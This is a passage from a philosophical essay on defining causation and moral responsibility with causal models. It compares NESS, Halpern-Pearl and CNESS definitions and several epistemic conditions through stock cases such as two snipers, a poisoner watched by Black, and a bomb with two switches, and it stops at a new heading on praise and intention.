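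In Newcomb's problem, the second assumption fails, because the predictor may respond to T directly. Let x be the small prize and z the large one. If everyone follows causal decision theory, they all take both boxes and average x + z(1 − p), where p is the probability that the predictor expects them to. If everyone follows evidential decision theory, and the predictor is accurate enough for them to take one box, they average z(1 − r), where r is the corresponding probability for them. Let Δ = p − r, which is the effect of the theory on the prediction. Causal decision theory does better by x − zΔ, so it wins only if

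Δ < x/z

With prizes of $1,000 and $1 million, the threshold is 0.001. If the predictor relies only on facts such as age and education, which the policy-maker's intervention doesn't change, Δ is 0 and causal decision theory comes out $1,000 ahead. If the predictor can also read signs of how people think, and Δ is 0.01, causal decision theory comes out $9,000 behind. Personal decision theorists also take both boxes, so they do as well as causal decision theorists if the predictor treats the two groups alike.

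Average winnings can be higher still under a theory that prescribes choosing at random. Suppose the small prize is half the large one, and that if people take both boxes with probability s, the predictor expects this with probability s². Average winnings, in units of the large prize, are then 0.5s + 1 − s². This is 1 if everyone takes one box and 0.5 if everyone takes both, but 1.0625 when s is 0.25.

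A causal decision theorist can accept all this and still take both boxes. Sjölander compares the effects of changing people's theories, and a policy-maker who cares about effects should teach people to take one box whenever Δ is above the threshold. But that doesn't mean someone already facing the boxes can change T.

### When other people saw it coming

Suppose a night watchman sleeps through half his shifts. A burglar who has studied his habits decides each afternoon whether to come that night. The burglar comes on 80 per cent of the nights when the watchman sleeps and 10 per cent of the others. The watchman can't see or hear the back door from his post, so his staying awake would not stop a burglar who had already set out. The burglar doesn't know this.

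One night the watchman sleeps and the burglar comes. The probability of a burglary was 0.8 conditional on his sleeping and 0.1 conditional on his staying awake. But if we intervene on whether he sleeps that night, the probability is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.45 either way. The probabilities under intervention are the right ones to compare for that night's sleep. We may blame him for sleeping on duty, but his sleep that night didn't make the burglary more likely. If we used the conditional probabilities, we would also have to hold smokers responsible for cancers that their genes caused.

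His habit is different, because the burglar could notice it. Suppose that if he had always stayed awake, the burglar would have come on only 10 per cent of nights, and that if he had always slept, the figure would have been 80 per cent. Intervening on the habit then changes the probability that the burglar comes on a given night by 0.7. This is relevant to his responsibility only if he could at some point have chosen the habit, perhaps when he took a second job that left him exhausted. The model should then have an agent variable for that earlier decision, and we should use the probabilities he assigned at that time. If it had never occurred to him that a burglar might be watching, he doesn't meet the epistemic condition for being responsible for the burglary.

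The watchman's employer may also have known about his habits and still left the back door unlocked. To judge the employer, we intervene on the lock and keep the equation for the watchman's sleep unchanged, because the employer could predict the sleep but didn't choose it. If a locked door would have kept the burglar out, the employer could have lowered the probability of a burglary from 0.45 to 0.

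## When did the agent's choice cause the outcome?

The employer who left the back door unlocked could have made a burglary less likely by locking it. But if the burglar came in through the roof and never tried the door, the employer would not be responsible for that burglary, whatever he expected when he left the door unlocked, because leaving it unlocked did not contribute to the burglary.

Beckers tests the causal condition in the objective setting (M, u), because whether a choice caused an outcome doesn't depend on what the agent believed. If the test used the agent's beliefs instead, a man who kills someone with a gun he believes is empty would not count as a cause of the death. We may well excuse him because he didn't know what would happen, but he still caused the death.

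### Three definitions

The but-for test clears both of the snipers who fire at the same moment. Work on responsibility has mostly used three alternatives to it.

The oldest is NESS, short for "necessary element of a sufficient set", which the legal scholar Richard Wright developed in the 1980s. Beckers translates it into causal models in three steps:

1. Some facts X=x are sufficient for Y=y if they guarantee it whatever values the other variables take. In symbols, [X←x, Z←z] Y=y holds in (M, u) for every z, where Z contains all the endogenous variables other than X and Y.
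2. X=x directly causes Y=y if both are true and there are further true facts W=w (possibly none) such that X=x and W=w together are sufficient for Y=y, but W=w alone is not.
3. X=x is a NESS cause of Y=y if a chain of direct causes leads from X=x to Y=y.

Each sniper's shot is sufficient for the death by itself, so each is a NESS cause even though the other shot is sufficient too.

The modified Halpern-Pearl definition keeps the but-for test but lets us hold some facts fixed while we apply it. In the version that Halpern and Pass (2025), in *Causality Without Causal Models*, restate, X=x is a cause of Y=y if:

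- X=x and Y=y are both true in (M, u);
- for some other value x′ and some set W of other variables, with actual values w, [X←x′, W←w] Y≠y holds in (M, u);
- X is minimal, meaning that if X stands for several variables at once, no smaller group of them would pass the same test.

Halpern and Pass use a loan application to show why we hold facts fixed. An applicant's gender may affect the lender's decision through salary and through prejudice about who repays. To isolate the effect through salary, we change gender while holding the lender's view of the applicant's reliability at its actual value.

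Neither sniper's shot passes this test alone, but the two together do, because [A1←0, A2←0] V=0 holds. Each shot is therefore part of a cause, and Beckers counts any part of a cause as a cause, as Halpern himself suggests.

Beckers's own definition, counterfactual NESS or CNESS, adds a condition to NESS. A path is a chain of variables leading from X to Y, and a subpath of p is a path whose variables all lie on p. X=x is a CNESS cause of Y=y if it is a NESS cause along some path p, and there is another value x′ such that, if X were set to x′ instead, X=x′ would not be a NESS cause of Y=y along p or any subpath of p. The act must therefore affect how the outcome comes about, but not necessarily whether it occurs.

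### The slower bullet

Suppose the first sniper is slightly faster. His bullet kills the victim, who collapses, and the second sniper's bullet misses. Philosophers call this late preemption. With H1 and H2 for the two hits, the equations are:

H1 = A1

H2 = A2 ∧ ¬H1

V = H1 ∨ H2

Both snipers shoot, so H1 = 1, H2 = 0 and V = 1. The faster shot is a NESS cause because it guarantees H1 = 1, which guarantees the death. It is also a Halpern-Pearl cause because, with H2 held at its actual value of 0, the victim would survive if the first sniper didn't shoot. The slower shot is not a cause under any of the three definitions, since it never led to a hit.

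Braham and van Hees can't get this result, because their games have no variables for the hits. Their test amounts to step 2 of NESS without step 3. In the model V = A1 ∨ A2, it counts the slower sniper as a cause. In the fuller model, it doesn't count even the faster sniper as a cause, because his shot doesn't guarantee the death if we set H1 and H2 to 0.

The Halpern-Pearl result also depends on which facts we may hold fixed. The definition lets us hold fixed only the values of individual variables. Halpern and Pass show that if we could also hold fixed a fact such as "at least one of the bullets missed", the slower shot would count as a cause.

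NESS has a problem when the first sniper holds his fire and the second kills the victim. Not shooting is a direct cause of H1 = 0, which is a direct cause of H2 = 1, which is a direct cause of the death. Under NESS, then, the first sniper caused the death by not shooting. Beckers imagines that the first sniper mistook his rifle for a flare gun and thought that firing it would warn the victim. Given those beliefs, he could have made the death less likely by firing, so a definition of responsibility that used NESS would make him responsible for it. Under CNESS he is not a cause, because if he had shot, he would have caused the death through H1, and the path from A1 to H1 to V is a subpath of the path from A1 to H1 to H2 to V.

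### The loader and the gang

Beckers's main argument against the Halpern-Pearl definition uses an example of Halpern and Pearl's own. One man loads a gun for a second man, who doesn't fire it. A third man loads and fires his own gun, and a prisoner dies:

Death = (Load ∧ Second) ∨ Third

Halpern and Pearl don't want to call the loading a cause, and under all three definitions it isn't one. But suppose the third man fires only if the second doesn't (Third = ¬Second). Then the prisoner would have lived if the first man had not loaded the gun and the second had fired it, because the third would not have fired. Neither change alone would have saved the prisoner. The loading is therefore part of a Halpern-Pearl cause, even though nobody fired the gun. It is still not a NESS or CNESS cause, because any set of true facts that guarantees the death still guarantees it when the loading is removed.

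This objection seems right. The loader meets the epistemic condition if he expected the second man to fire. In that case, unless he fails the causal condition, he counts as responsible for a death in which his gun played no part.

The gang case shows the opposite error. A leader orders his gang to join him in shooting someone, and they obey. For one gang member, the equations are Member = Leader and Death = Member ∨ Leader. If the leader had not acted, nobody would have shot, so Leader=1 passes the but-for test. Member=1 fails it, and the minimality condition rules out combining it with Leader=1, which is a cause by itself. The gang member is therefore not counted as a cause. Rosenberg and Glymour, who devised the case, call this "morally intolerable". Under NESS and CNESS, each shot is a cause.

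The objection depends on using one variable for both the leader's order and the leader's shot. If we give each its own variable, the equations become Member = Order, Leader = Order and Death = Member ∨ Leader. The two shots together then form a minimal cause, as they did for the two snipers, and the gang member's shot is part of it. This is arguably the better model, because an order and a shot are different events.

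Both the Halpern-Pearl and CNESS definitions also require only one alternative that would have avoided the outcome, however hard that alternative was to find. In an example from Halpern and Pass, Bob is in a room with a bomb that he could defuse by entering a secret 100-digit code. He runs away and it explodes. His running away is a cause, because one of the codes he could have entered would have stopped the explosion. Halpern and Pass also consider a definition that depends on what he would actually have entered if he had stayed. Under the unmodified definitions, the epistemic condition has to excuse him.

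### Jones and Black

In a Frankfurt case, named after the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, someone seems responsible even though a hidden backup made the result inevitable. In the version that Beckers takes from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, Jones poisons Smith, who dies. Jones doesn't know that Black was watching. If Jones had not used the poison, Black would have handed him a gun and manipulated him into shooting Smith. The equations are:

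Black = ¬Poison

Shoot = Black

Death = Poison ∨ Shoot

Jones's set D contains Poison but not Shoot. Shooting Smith would be a movement of Jones's body, but Black determines whether it happens. If D included Shoot, Jones could choose neither to poison Smith nor to shoot him, and Smith would live, which the story rules out.

The poisoning is a cause under all three definitions. It guarantees the death, so it is a NESS cause. If we hold Shoot at 0 and remove the poison, Smith lives, so the poisoning is a Halpern-Pearl cause. It is also a CNESS cause, since not poisoning Smith would have led to his death only through Black and the gun. Jones meets the epistemic condition, because he thinks Smith will live if he doesn't poison him. Braham and van Hees suggest we might suppose Jones knows about Black, but Beckers replies that the whole literature treats Jones's ignorance as crucial.

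Suppose instead that Jones had refused to use the poison and Black had stepped in. Jones's body would have fired the shot, but he would not have chosen to fire it. His refusal would not have been a CNESS cause of the death either, because poisoning Smith would have killed him by a subpath of the same path. So Jones would not have been responsible for the death, which seems right.

### The injection again

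The Jones who gives a fatal injection is a harder case. The true equations for his patient were:

Reaction = Inject

Death = Reaction ∨ ¬Inject

The injection caused the reaction and the reaction caused the death, so the injection is a NESS cause of the death. It is not a Halpern-Pearl cause, because without it the patient still dies, either of the disease or, if Reaction is held at 1, of the reaction.

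Beckers then adds a killer behind the curtain, who shoots the patient if and only if Jones doesn't inject. Standby is 1 if this killer shoots and 0 otherwise. The equations are now Reaction = Inject, Standby = ¬Inject and Death = Reaction ∨ Standby. If we hold Standby at its actual value of 0, the patient lives without the injection, so the injection becomes a Halpern-Pearl cause.

If we substitute the equation for Standby into the one for Death, we get the original equation for Death. The two models therefore give the same result for every intervention on Inject, Reaction and Death. In 2019, Beckers complained that adding an intermediate event was "enough to flip a responsibility judgment", and he preferred NESS, under which the injection is a cause in both models.

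His later definition seems to have the same problem. In the model without the killer, the injection causes the death along the path from Inject to Reaction to Death, while not injecting would cause it along the direct path from Inject to Death. Both variables on the direct path are also on the longer one, so the direct path is a subpath and the injection is not a CNESS cause. With the killer in the model, not injecting would cause the death only through Standby. Standby is not on the injection's path, so the injection is a CNESS cause.

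Some definitions give the same result in both models but have problems in other cases. Under an earlier definition by Beckers and Joost Vennekens, an act causes an outcome only if some alternative to the act would not have been a NESS cause of the outcome along any path. The last row of the table gives its result for a standard case of early preemption, in which the backup never starts. A trainee assassin shoots a victim, and a supervisor would have fired if the trainee had not.

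| Possible cause of the death | NESS | Beckers and Vennekens | Halpern-Pearl | CNESS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The injection, without the killer | yes | no | no | no |
| The injection, with the killer | yes | no | yes | yes |
| The first sniper not shooting | yes | no | no | no |
| The trainee's shot | yes | no | yes | yes |

NESS is stable, but it counts a sniper's not shooting as a cause of death. The definition of Beckers and Vennekens is also stable, but under it, an assassin who shot his victim dead did not cause the death. Beckers introduced subpaths to avoid both results, but they also make CNESS sensitive to the extra variable.

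### Does the choice of variables decide who is responsible?

Jones has the same beliefs and makes the same choice in both models. Under Beckers's 2023 definition, he is responsible for the death if there is a killer behind the curtain, but not if there is only the disease.

The differences between these stories may justify different verdicts, but we can also change the verdict without changing the story, by describing the patient's illness in more detail. Let Attack be 1 if the disease runs its fatal course, so that Attack = ¬Inject and Death = Reaction ∨ Attack. These are the equations for the killer with one variable renamed, so the injection is now a cause under both Halpern-Pearl and CNESS.

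The model without Attack also treats Jones's two options unequally. Suppose he hadn't injected and the patient had died of the disease. Not injecting would then have been a CNESS cause of the death, because injecting would have led to death only through Reaction, which is not on the direct path. Holding Reaction at 0 shows that not injecting would have been a Halpern-Pearl cause too. So in this model Jones causes the death if he withholds the injection but not if he gives it, only because the reaction has its own variable and the disease's attack doesn't.

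Halpern welcomed this dependence on the model because it turns a dispute about causes into one about which model is better. That helps when one of the models has an error, but here both are correct and one just contains more detail.

Intuition doesn't settle which verdict is right, because the same equations also fit a story about which most philosophers give the opposite answer. An engineer flips a switch, so a train takes the right-hand track instead of the left. The tracks rejoin, and the train arrives just as it would have anyway. With the equations Right = Flip, Left = ¬Flip and Arrive = Right ∨ Left, this story has the same structure as the injection with the killer. Under both Halpern-Pearl and CNESS, flipping the switch caused the arrival, but Beckers (2026) reports in *Difference-Making without Making a Difference* that the majority view is that it did not.

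Beckers criticises two philosophers, Holger Andreas and Mario Günther, who have proposed seven definitions of causation and changed their minds about how switches differ from backups. They first distinguished the two by structure, because the usual model of the trainee assassin has an extra variable for the supervisor's intention. Later they relied on whether the backup would violate a norm. Beckers's counterexample is a trainee surgeon who saves a patient while a supervisor stands ready to operate. Under the norm-based test, the trainee assassin's shot is a cause of the victim's death, but the trainee surgeon's operation is not a cause of the patient's survival, because a supervisor who intends to operate violates no norm. Beckers concludes that intuitions can't serve as fixed data if their own defenders keep revising them.

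In his 2019 slides, Beckers suggested looking for properties that hold in all "appropriate" models, but that still requires a rule about which models are appropriate. A natural rule for judging responsibility is to give every route from the agent's options to the outcome its own variable, as we did with Attack. This treats Jones's options equally and makes the injection a cause. It also makes the engineer a cause of the train's arrival, but that does little harm because she fails the epistemic condition. She knows that the tracks rejoin, so she doesn't believe that she could have made the arrival, or her causing it, any less likely. If she had wrongly thought that the left-hand track led over a cliff, she would be in the same position as Jones, and it would be reasonable to hold her responsible for the train's safe arrival.

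### When several outcomes are possible

Some sensitivity to variables comes from requiring every equation to give a single result. Beckers's nondeterministic models drop this requirement. When we change something in such a model, each variable keeps its actual value as long as its causes keep theirs. If its causes change, any value that the equation allows is possible again. *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025), also by Beckers, justifies this on the grounds that we learn from the actual world only that the actual causes had their actual effects. We can then say that a victim might have lived without claiming that they would have.

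*Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Beckers, 2025) defines causation for both kinds of model. X=x is a cause of Y=y if Y might have been different had X been different, either in the model itself or in a simplified version of it. We simplify a model by removing arrows from its diagram. An equation that loses a variable then allows every result that variable could have produced. We can't remove an arrow if another route still leads from its start to its end, and each variable's remaining causes must still guarantee the value it actually had.

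In the late preemption case, we can remove the arrow from H2 to V. The victim then dies if H1 is 1 and may live or die if H1 is 0. If the first sniper had not shot, the victim might have lived, so his shot is a cause. The slower sniper's shot is not a cause because no permitted simplification makes the death depend on it.

Under this definition too, whether the injection is a cause depends on the model. In the model without the killer, we can't remove the arrow from Inject to Death, because the route through Reaction remains. We can't remove either of the other two arrows, because the remaining causes would no longer guarantee what happened, so the injection is not a cause. With the killer in the model, we can remove the arrow from Standby to Death, and the injection is then a cause.

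The definition does fix another case. Suppose the first sniper doesn't shoot, the second kills the victim, and we add a variable for whether the first sniper's aim is accurate. In an equivalent story about children throwing rocks at a bottle, Beckers found that adding such a variable made not throwing a cause under his definition in *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (2021). Under the new definition, not throwing isn't a cause with or without the variable. Beckers would rather leave the variable out and write an equation in which a throw may or may not hit.

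Beckers bases the 2025 definition on the use of causal claims in learning and communicating causal models, not on intuitions about cases. This avoids relying on unstable intuitions, but gives us no particular reason to expect the definition to identify the people who deserve blame.

### The probability of causing an outcome

According to *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026), the probability of causing an outcome in a deterministic model is just the total probability of the cases in which a yes-or-no test counts the choice as a cause. The probability therefore depends on the choice of variables whenever those verdicts do. Jones gave probability 0.72 to the patient having only the allergy and 0.18 to the patient having both conditions. Under CNESS, his probability that injecting would cause the death is 0.72 without a variable for the disease's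 attack and 0.72 + 0.18 = 0.9 with one.

The nondeterministic model of Jones's case contains only the probabilities of death with the injection (0.9) and without it (0.2). In this model, the 2025 definition counts any death after an injection as caused by it, since the patient might have lived without it. By the same reasoning, it also counts any death without an injection as caused by not injecting. The probability that either choice causes the death is therefore the probability of death given that choice. The injection would still count as a cause if the patient had a 99 per cent chance of dying without it, because the definition requires only that the patient might have lived, however small the chance.

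In *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models*, Watson and Beckers (2026) study a measure that does take this into account: the probability that the outcome would occur with the act and would not occur without it. For Jones, this probability was 0.72. If an unmeasured factor affects the outcome, data usually give only a range for this probability. Watson and Beckers prove that allowing chance into the equations doesn't narrow this range by itself, though it makes some new assumptions possible.

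One of these is that a treatment never lowers the chance of recovery for any kind of patient. This is weaker than the usual assumption that the treatment never prevents a recovery. Suppose a patient has a 0.6 chance of recovery with treatment and 0.3 without it. The treatment improves the patient's chances, but the probability that the patient would recover without it and not with it is still 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12.

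Watson and Beckers apply the assumption to a trial in which 49 per cent of treated patients and 21 per cent of untreated patients recover. They consider a cautious doctor who treats a patient only if the probability of harming them in this way is below 0.14.

| What the doctor relies on | Probability of harm |
|---|---|
| The trial alone | 0 to 0.21 |
| The trial and observational data | 0 to 0.16 |
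| The same data, and treatment never lowers the chance of recovery | 0 to 0.115 |
| The same data, and treatment never prevents a recovery | 0 |

The data alone don't settle the matter, but the weaker assumption is enough to justify treatment.

These probabilities still use the but-for test, so they can't replace a definition of causation in cases with a backup. If each of the two snipers is certain that the other will shoot and hit, each gives probability 0 to the possibility that the victim will die if that sniper shoots and live if he doesn't.

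## Which probability must the agent have failed to lower?

The sniper who is certain that his colleague will fire can lower the probability that he himself causes the death, but not the probability of the death. Whether he meets the epistemic condition depends on which of these we compare. There are three proposals. Each requires that, by the agent's own probabilities before acting, some available act a′ would have done better than the chosen act a:

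- For Braham and van Hees, a′ was less likely to cause the outcome: Pr(A=a causes O=o) > Pr(A=a′ causes O=o).
- For Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, a′ made the outcome itself less likely: Pr(O=o | [A←a]) > Pr(O=o | [A←a′]).
- For Beckers in 2023, a′ either made the outcome less likely, or left its probability the same and was less likely to cause it.

In their 2009 draft, Braham and van Hees considered every combination of choices that the other players might rationally make. They defined a strategy's "avoidance potential" as the number of these combinations in which the agent would not be a cause. Their later paper uses probabilities instead of counts. Beckers relied on their condition alone in 2019, but by 2023 he used it only to break ties.

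Any of the three removes the circularity from Beckers's schema, which requires the agent to believe that another act would have avoided responsibility. An agent who knows he could have minimised the relevant probability believes that doing so would have kept him from meeting the condition, and so from being responsible.

The proposals usually agree, because nobody can cause an outcome that doesn't occur, and the surest way to make an outcome occur is often to cause it oneself. To choose between them, we need cases where they conflict.

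### A bomb with two switches

In an example from Beckers, one assassin controls a switch S1 and another, whom we can call the bomber, controls a switch S2. The switches connect three detonators to a bomb, B:

D1 = S1 ∧ ¬S2

D2 = S2 ∧ ¬S1

D3 = S1

B = D1 ∨ D2 ∨ D3

The bomber thinks there is a 0.6 probability that the other man will turn on S1. The bomber turns on S2, which guarantees an explosion. The other man leaves S1 off, and the bomb explodes through D2.

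| S1 | Probability | If the bomber turns S2 on | If he leaves S2 off |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | 0.6 | Explosion, which he does not cause | Explosion, which he helps to cause |
| Off | 0.4 | Explosion, which he causes | No explosion |

The top-right entry is surprising. If S1 is on and S2 is off, D1 and D3 both set off the bomb, and D1 works only because S2 is off. Leaving S2 off is therefore a cause, just as each sniper's shot is a cause when both bullets hit. NESS, the modified Halpern-Pearl definition and CNESS all give the results in this table.

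Turning S2 on raises the probability of an explosion from 0.6 to 1, but it lowers the probability that the bomber causes one from 0.6 to 0.4. Braham and van Hees's condition excuses him because he has minimised his chance of causing the explosion. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's condition does not excuse him, and neither does Beckers's. Beckers thinks the bomber is plainly responsible because he knowingly made the explosion more likely, and that seems right.

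However, the example works only if the model includes the detonators. The equations imply that the bomb explodes if and only if at least one switch is on, so without the detonators the model is just B = S1 ∨ S2, which has the same form as the model of the two snipers. Turning S2 on then causes the explosion with probability 1, and leaving it off never does, so the bomber is also responsible under Braham and van Hees's condition. Their own games don't include detonators, so their original theory gets this case right. The problem arises only when we translate the theory into a more detailed causal model.

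A different example avoids this problem. Suppose a caretaker has taken a bribe to leave one of a warehouse's two gates unlocked, and can choose which. He thinks there is a 0.6 probability that one gang will come to the left gate while another climbs the wall, and a 0.4 probability that a single gang will come to the right gate. Any gang that gets in will take part in a robbery. Let A be 1 if he unlocks the right gate and 0 if he unlocks the left:

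Robbery = Wall ∨ (Left ∧ ¬A) ∨ (Right ∧ A)

If the caretaker unlocks the right gate, a robbery is certain, but the probability that he helps to cause it is only 0.4. If he unlocks the left gate, the probability of a robbery and the probability that he helps to cause one are both 0.6. These probabilities match the bomber's, but this model has no intermediate variables to remove. The caretaker could not defend unlocking the right gate by saying that he had minimized the probability of helping to cause a robbery, so the probability of the outcome must itself count for something.

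We could also remove the conflict by changing what "cause" means. *Quantifying Responsibility with Probabilistic Causation* (2021) adopts the philosopher Peter Vallentyne's proposal that a choice causes an outcome to the degree that it raises the outcome's objective chance. Beckers points out that if we use the agent's probabilities instead of objective chances, lowering the probability of the outcome is the same as lowering the probability of causing it. But if each sniper is bound to fire and hit, neither shot raises the chance of the victim's death, so neither counts as a cause.

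### The sniper who is certain

If a sniper is certain that his colleague will shoot the victim, he assigns probability 1 to the victim's death whether or not he fires himself. He is therefore not responsible under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's condition. If his colleague is equally certain about him, the condition implies that neither is responsible for a death they deliberately brought about. Beckers calls this unacceptable and suggests that anyone who finds such certainty unrealistic should imagine a firing squad of ten. Braham and van Hees had also held the snipers responsible.

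Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept the opposite verdict in similar cases. If Jones is certain that Black would make him shoot Smith, they give him no blame for poisoning Smith. They compare him to someone who votes for a candidate whom the army would install anyway. They add that nobody can be certain of such things in real life, but this helps very little. If a sniper is 99.9 per cent sure that his colleague will kill the victim, firing raises the probability of death by only 0.001, and his blame on their measure is also only 0.001.

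The sniper example seems to support adding a test of causation, as Beckers does, but another example from the same draft by Braham and van Hees counts against it. Joan wants to go to a wedding with two friends. One insists on going to a Bob Dylan concert instead, and the other will go to the wedding only if all three do, so Joan goes to the cinema with her. Braham and van Hees think it would be counterintuitive to hold Joan responsible for the three of them not being at the wedding together.

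Yet she is responsible under their definition. The three could not have been there together whatever Joan did, but her going to the cinema was enough by itself to rule it out, so it was a cause. If she had gone to the wedding alone, that would not have been a cause. Beckers's tie-break gives the same result, because the outcome is certain under both of Joan's options and only one of them causes it.

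| Agent | Probability of the outcome: chosen act, alternative | Probability of causing it: chosen act, alternative | Braham and van Hees | Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner | Beckers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bomber | 1, 0.6 | 0.4, 0.6 | not met | met | met |
| The certain sniper | 1, 1 | 1, 0 | met | not met | met |
| Joan | 1, 1 | 1, 0 | met | not met | met |

The two probabilities are the same for the sniper and Joan, so no rule based only on them can hold him responsible and excuse her. The obvious difference is that he wanted the victim dead, while she would have liked all three of them to go to the wedding. Beckers's guiding idea, that a responsible agent tried to produce the outcome and succeeded, distinguishes the two cases, but his formal condition doesn't because it leaves out what the agent wants. Beckers could reply that Joan is responsible but not to blame, since nothing bad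 happened, but then being responsible would mean very little.

A defender of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner could also describe the outcome more narrowly. The probability that the sniper's own bullet hits the victim is 1 if he fires and 0 if he doesn't, so he can be responsible for shooting the victim even if he is not responsible for the death. Similarly, Joan can be responsible for her own absence from the wedding but not for the failure of the joint plan. This treats the two cases alike without absurdity, but it still implies that nobody is responsible for the victim's death.

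Another weakness of the tie-break is that it applies only to exact ties. Suppose the sniper thinks his colleague will aim more carefully if left to do the job alone, so that the victim will die with probability 0.98 if both men fire and 0.99 if only the colleague does. In that case, his firing makes the death slightly less likely. Neither part of Beckers's condition applies, so under that condition the sniper is not responsible for the death, even if his bullet pierces the victim's heart. It is hard to believe that a difference of 0.01 could determine whether he is responsible.

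### Degrees of responsibility

A measure of degree might avoid such sudden jumps. Before any discount for cost, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner measure blameworthiness by how much more likely the chosen act made the outcome than the alternative would have:

δ = max(0, Pr(O=o | [A←a]) − Pr(O=o | [A←a′]))

Beckers uses the same difference, which he calls CS_e, without the lower limit of 0. He then defines CS_ac as the corresponding difference in the probability of causing the outcome. If the agent is responsible at all, the degree of responsibility is

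d = CS_e + α × max(0, CS_ac)

Here the weight α expresses how much the probability of causing the outcome matters compared with the probability of the outcome. Both differences compare the chosen act with the same alternative, which is the act least likely to cause the outcome among those that make the outcome least likely.

For the bomber, this alternative is to leave S2 off. CS_e is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 and CS_ac is 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2. The formula replaces the negative number with 0, so d = 0.4. The bomber therefore gets no credit for making himself less likely to be the cause. For the certain sniper, CS_e is 0 and CS_ac is 1, so d = α.

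Beckers also compares two snipers, one reliable and one who has doubts and almost never shoots. This time both fire, and both bullets kill. Suppose the reliable sniper expected the other to fire with probability 0.1, and the unreliable sniper expected the reliable one to fire with probability 0.9. If the reliable sniper had held his fire, he would have expected the victim to die with probability only 0.1, so his degree of responsibility is (1 − 0.1) + α = 0.9 + α. The unreliable sniper's is (1 − 0.9) + α = 0.1 + α. Beckers thinks the reliable sniper should be more responsible, and he cites experiments in which people judge similar cases this way.

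Chockler and Halpern had proposed a different measure, based on how close an act was to being decisive. If k other things would have to change before the outcome depended on the act, the act's degree of responsibility is 1/(1 + k). When a candidate wins by 6 votes to 5, every vote for the winner is decisive and has degree of responsibility 1. When the result is 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote was decisive, so each vote's degree is 1/6. Chockler and Halpern define an agent's degree of blame as the average degree of responsibility over the situations that the agent thinks possible.

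A sniper's shot scores 1 if his colleague doesn't fire and 1/2 if the colleague does, so the reliable sniper's degree of blame is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 1/2 = 0.95.

| Agent | Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, ignoring cost | Chockler and Halpern | Beckers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable sniper | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.9 + α |
| Unreliable sniper | 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.1 + α |
| Certain sniper | 0 | 0.5 | α |

For two snipers, Chockler and Halpern's figure is half of Beckers's d when α is 1. In a firing squad of ten in which everyone is certain of the others, Chockler and Halpern give each member 1/10, while Beckers gives each member α, however large the squad is. Those who think that each person's responsibility shrinks as the group grows will prefer Chockler and Halpern's measure.

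### How much should causing the outcome weigh?

Beckers doesn't propose a value for α, though it affects both which agent is more responsible and by how much. The certain sniper is more responsible than the bomber if α is above 0.4 and less responsible if it is below. If α is 0.1, the reliable sniper is five times as responsible as the unreliable one (1.0 against 0.2), but if α is 1, he is less than twice as responsible (1.9 against 1.1). The scale also has no fixed maximum, since a lone sniper who is sure to hit scores 1 + α.

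There is a deeper difficulty. Beckers holds that raising the probability of the outcome "trumps" raising the probability of causing it, but a weighted sum lets either one outweigh the other. Suppose a sniper thinks his colleague will fire, and kill, with probability 0.8. He has three options:

- He can stay at home. The victim dies with probability 0.8, and he has no part in it.
- He can set his rifle to fire at the same moment as his colleague's. The victim still dies with probability 0.8, but he helps to cause the death whenever it occurs. If it does, d = 0.8α.
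- He can set his rifle to fire only if his colleague's doesn't. The victim is now certain to die, but the probability that he causes the death is only 0.2. If he does cause it, d = 0.2 + 0.2α.

If the outcome comes first, acting as a backup should be worse, because it takes away the victim's only chance. But joining in has the higher score if α is above 1/3, and if the colleague fires with probability 0.99, that threshold drops to about 0.01. So the outcome keeps its priority in every such case only if α is negligible, and then the certain sniper's responsibility is negligible too, which is very close to the result Beckers introduced his tie-break to avoid. He has to give up either the strict priority or the idea that the certain sniper is responsible to a serious degree, and giving up the priority looks better.

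### Which alternatives should count?

Under the conditions above, it matters whether some other act would have done better, but not whether anyone could reasonably have expected the agent to do it. Braham and van Hees include only "eligible" alternatives. They contrast a Sunday pleasure ride in a sport utility vehicle with a drive of the same length to take a woman in labour to hospital. Both trips emit the same amount of carbon dioxide, but staying at home is an eligible alternative only to the pleasure ride. Eligibility can depend on what other people are doing. For example, lying may be eligible if other people will do something terrible unless the agent lies. Braham and van Hees leave the question of which acts are eligible to a separate moral theory.

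Beckers counts every value of the action variable as an alternative, however much hardship it would bring the agent, and leaves that hardship to a later theory of blame. On his definition, a driver who hands over his car at gunpoint, knowing the thief will use it in a robbery, is responsible for the robbery, though he may not be blameworthy.

This makes the yes-or-no condition very easy to meet. The man who runs away from the bomb could have defused it with a secret 100-digit code. Any code he tried would have had a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ probability of being right, so trying one would have made both the explosion and his causing it very slightly less likely. He therefore meets all three epistemic conditions if every alternative counts. His degree of responsibility on Beckers's measure is only (1 + α) × 10⁻¹⁰⁰, but he is still responsible under the definition. If only reasonable alternatives count, he is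 completely excused, since nobody could demand that he stay and almost certainly die.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner take a middle course by discounting for cost, multiplying δ by (N − c)/N. When N was 100 and refusing had an extra cost of 95, the driver's blameworthiness fell from 1 to 0.05. With several alternatives, they apply the discount to each and take the largest result. Suppose the driver could also have handed over the car and then called the police, which would have lowered the probability of the robbery from 1 to 0.6 at an extra cost of 10. The result for this alternative is 0.4 × 90/100 = 0.36, which is larger than the 0.05 for refusing. His degree of blameworthiness is therefore 0.36, and he has it because he failed to call the police, not because he failed to risk his life.

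This result is attractive, but it depends on N. If N is 1,000, refusing gives 905/1,000 = 0.905 and calling the police gives 0.4 × 990/1,000 = 0.396. His blameworthiness rises to 0.905 and now comes from his failure to risk his life. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner expect N to vary with the situation. Braham and van Hees leave us to decide which acts are eligible, and choosing N is much the same decision.

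The discount also uses the agent's own utilities. Suppose a miser could save a stranger's life by paying for a taxi to hospital, but would hate losing the money as much as most people would hate losing a finger. His cost is then very large, so if he refuses, the formula removes most of his blame. Most of us would say his attitude to money makes him more blameworthy. Measuring costs by an independent standard of what it is reasonable to demand avoids this problem, so it seems better than using the agent's preferences.

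### Praise and intention

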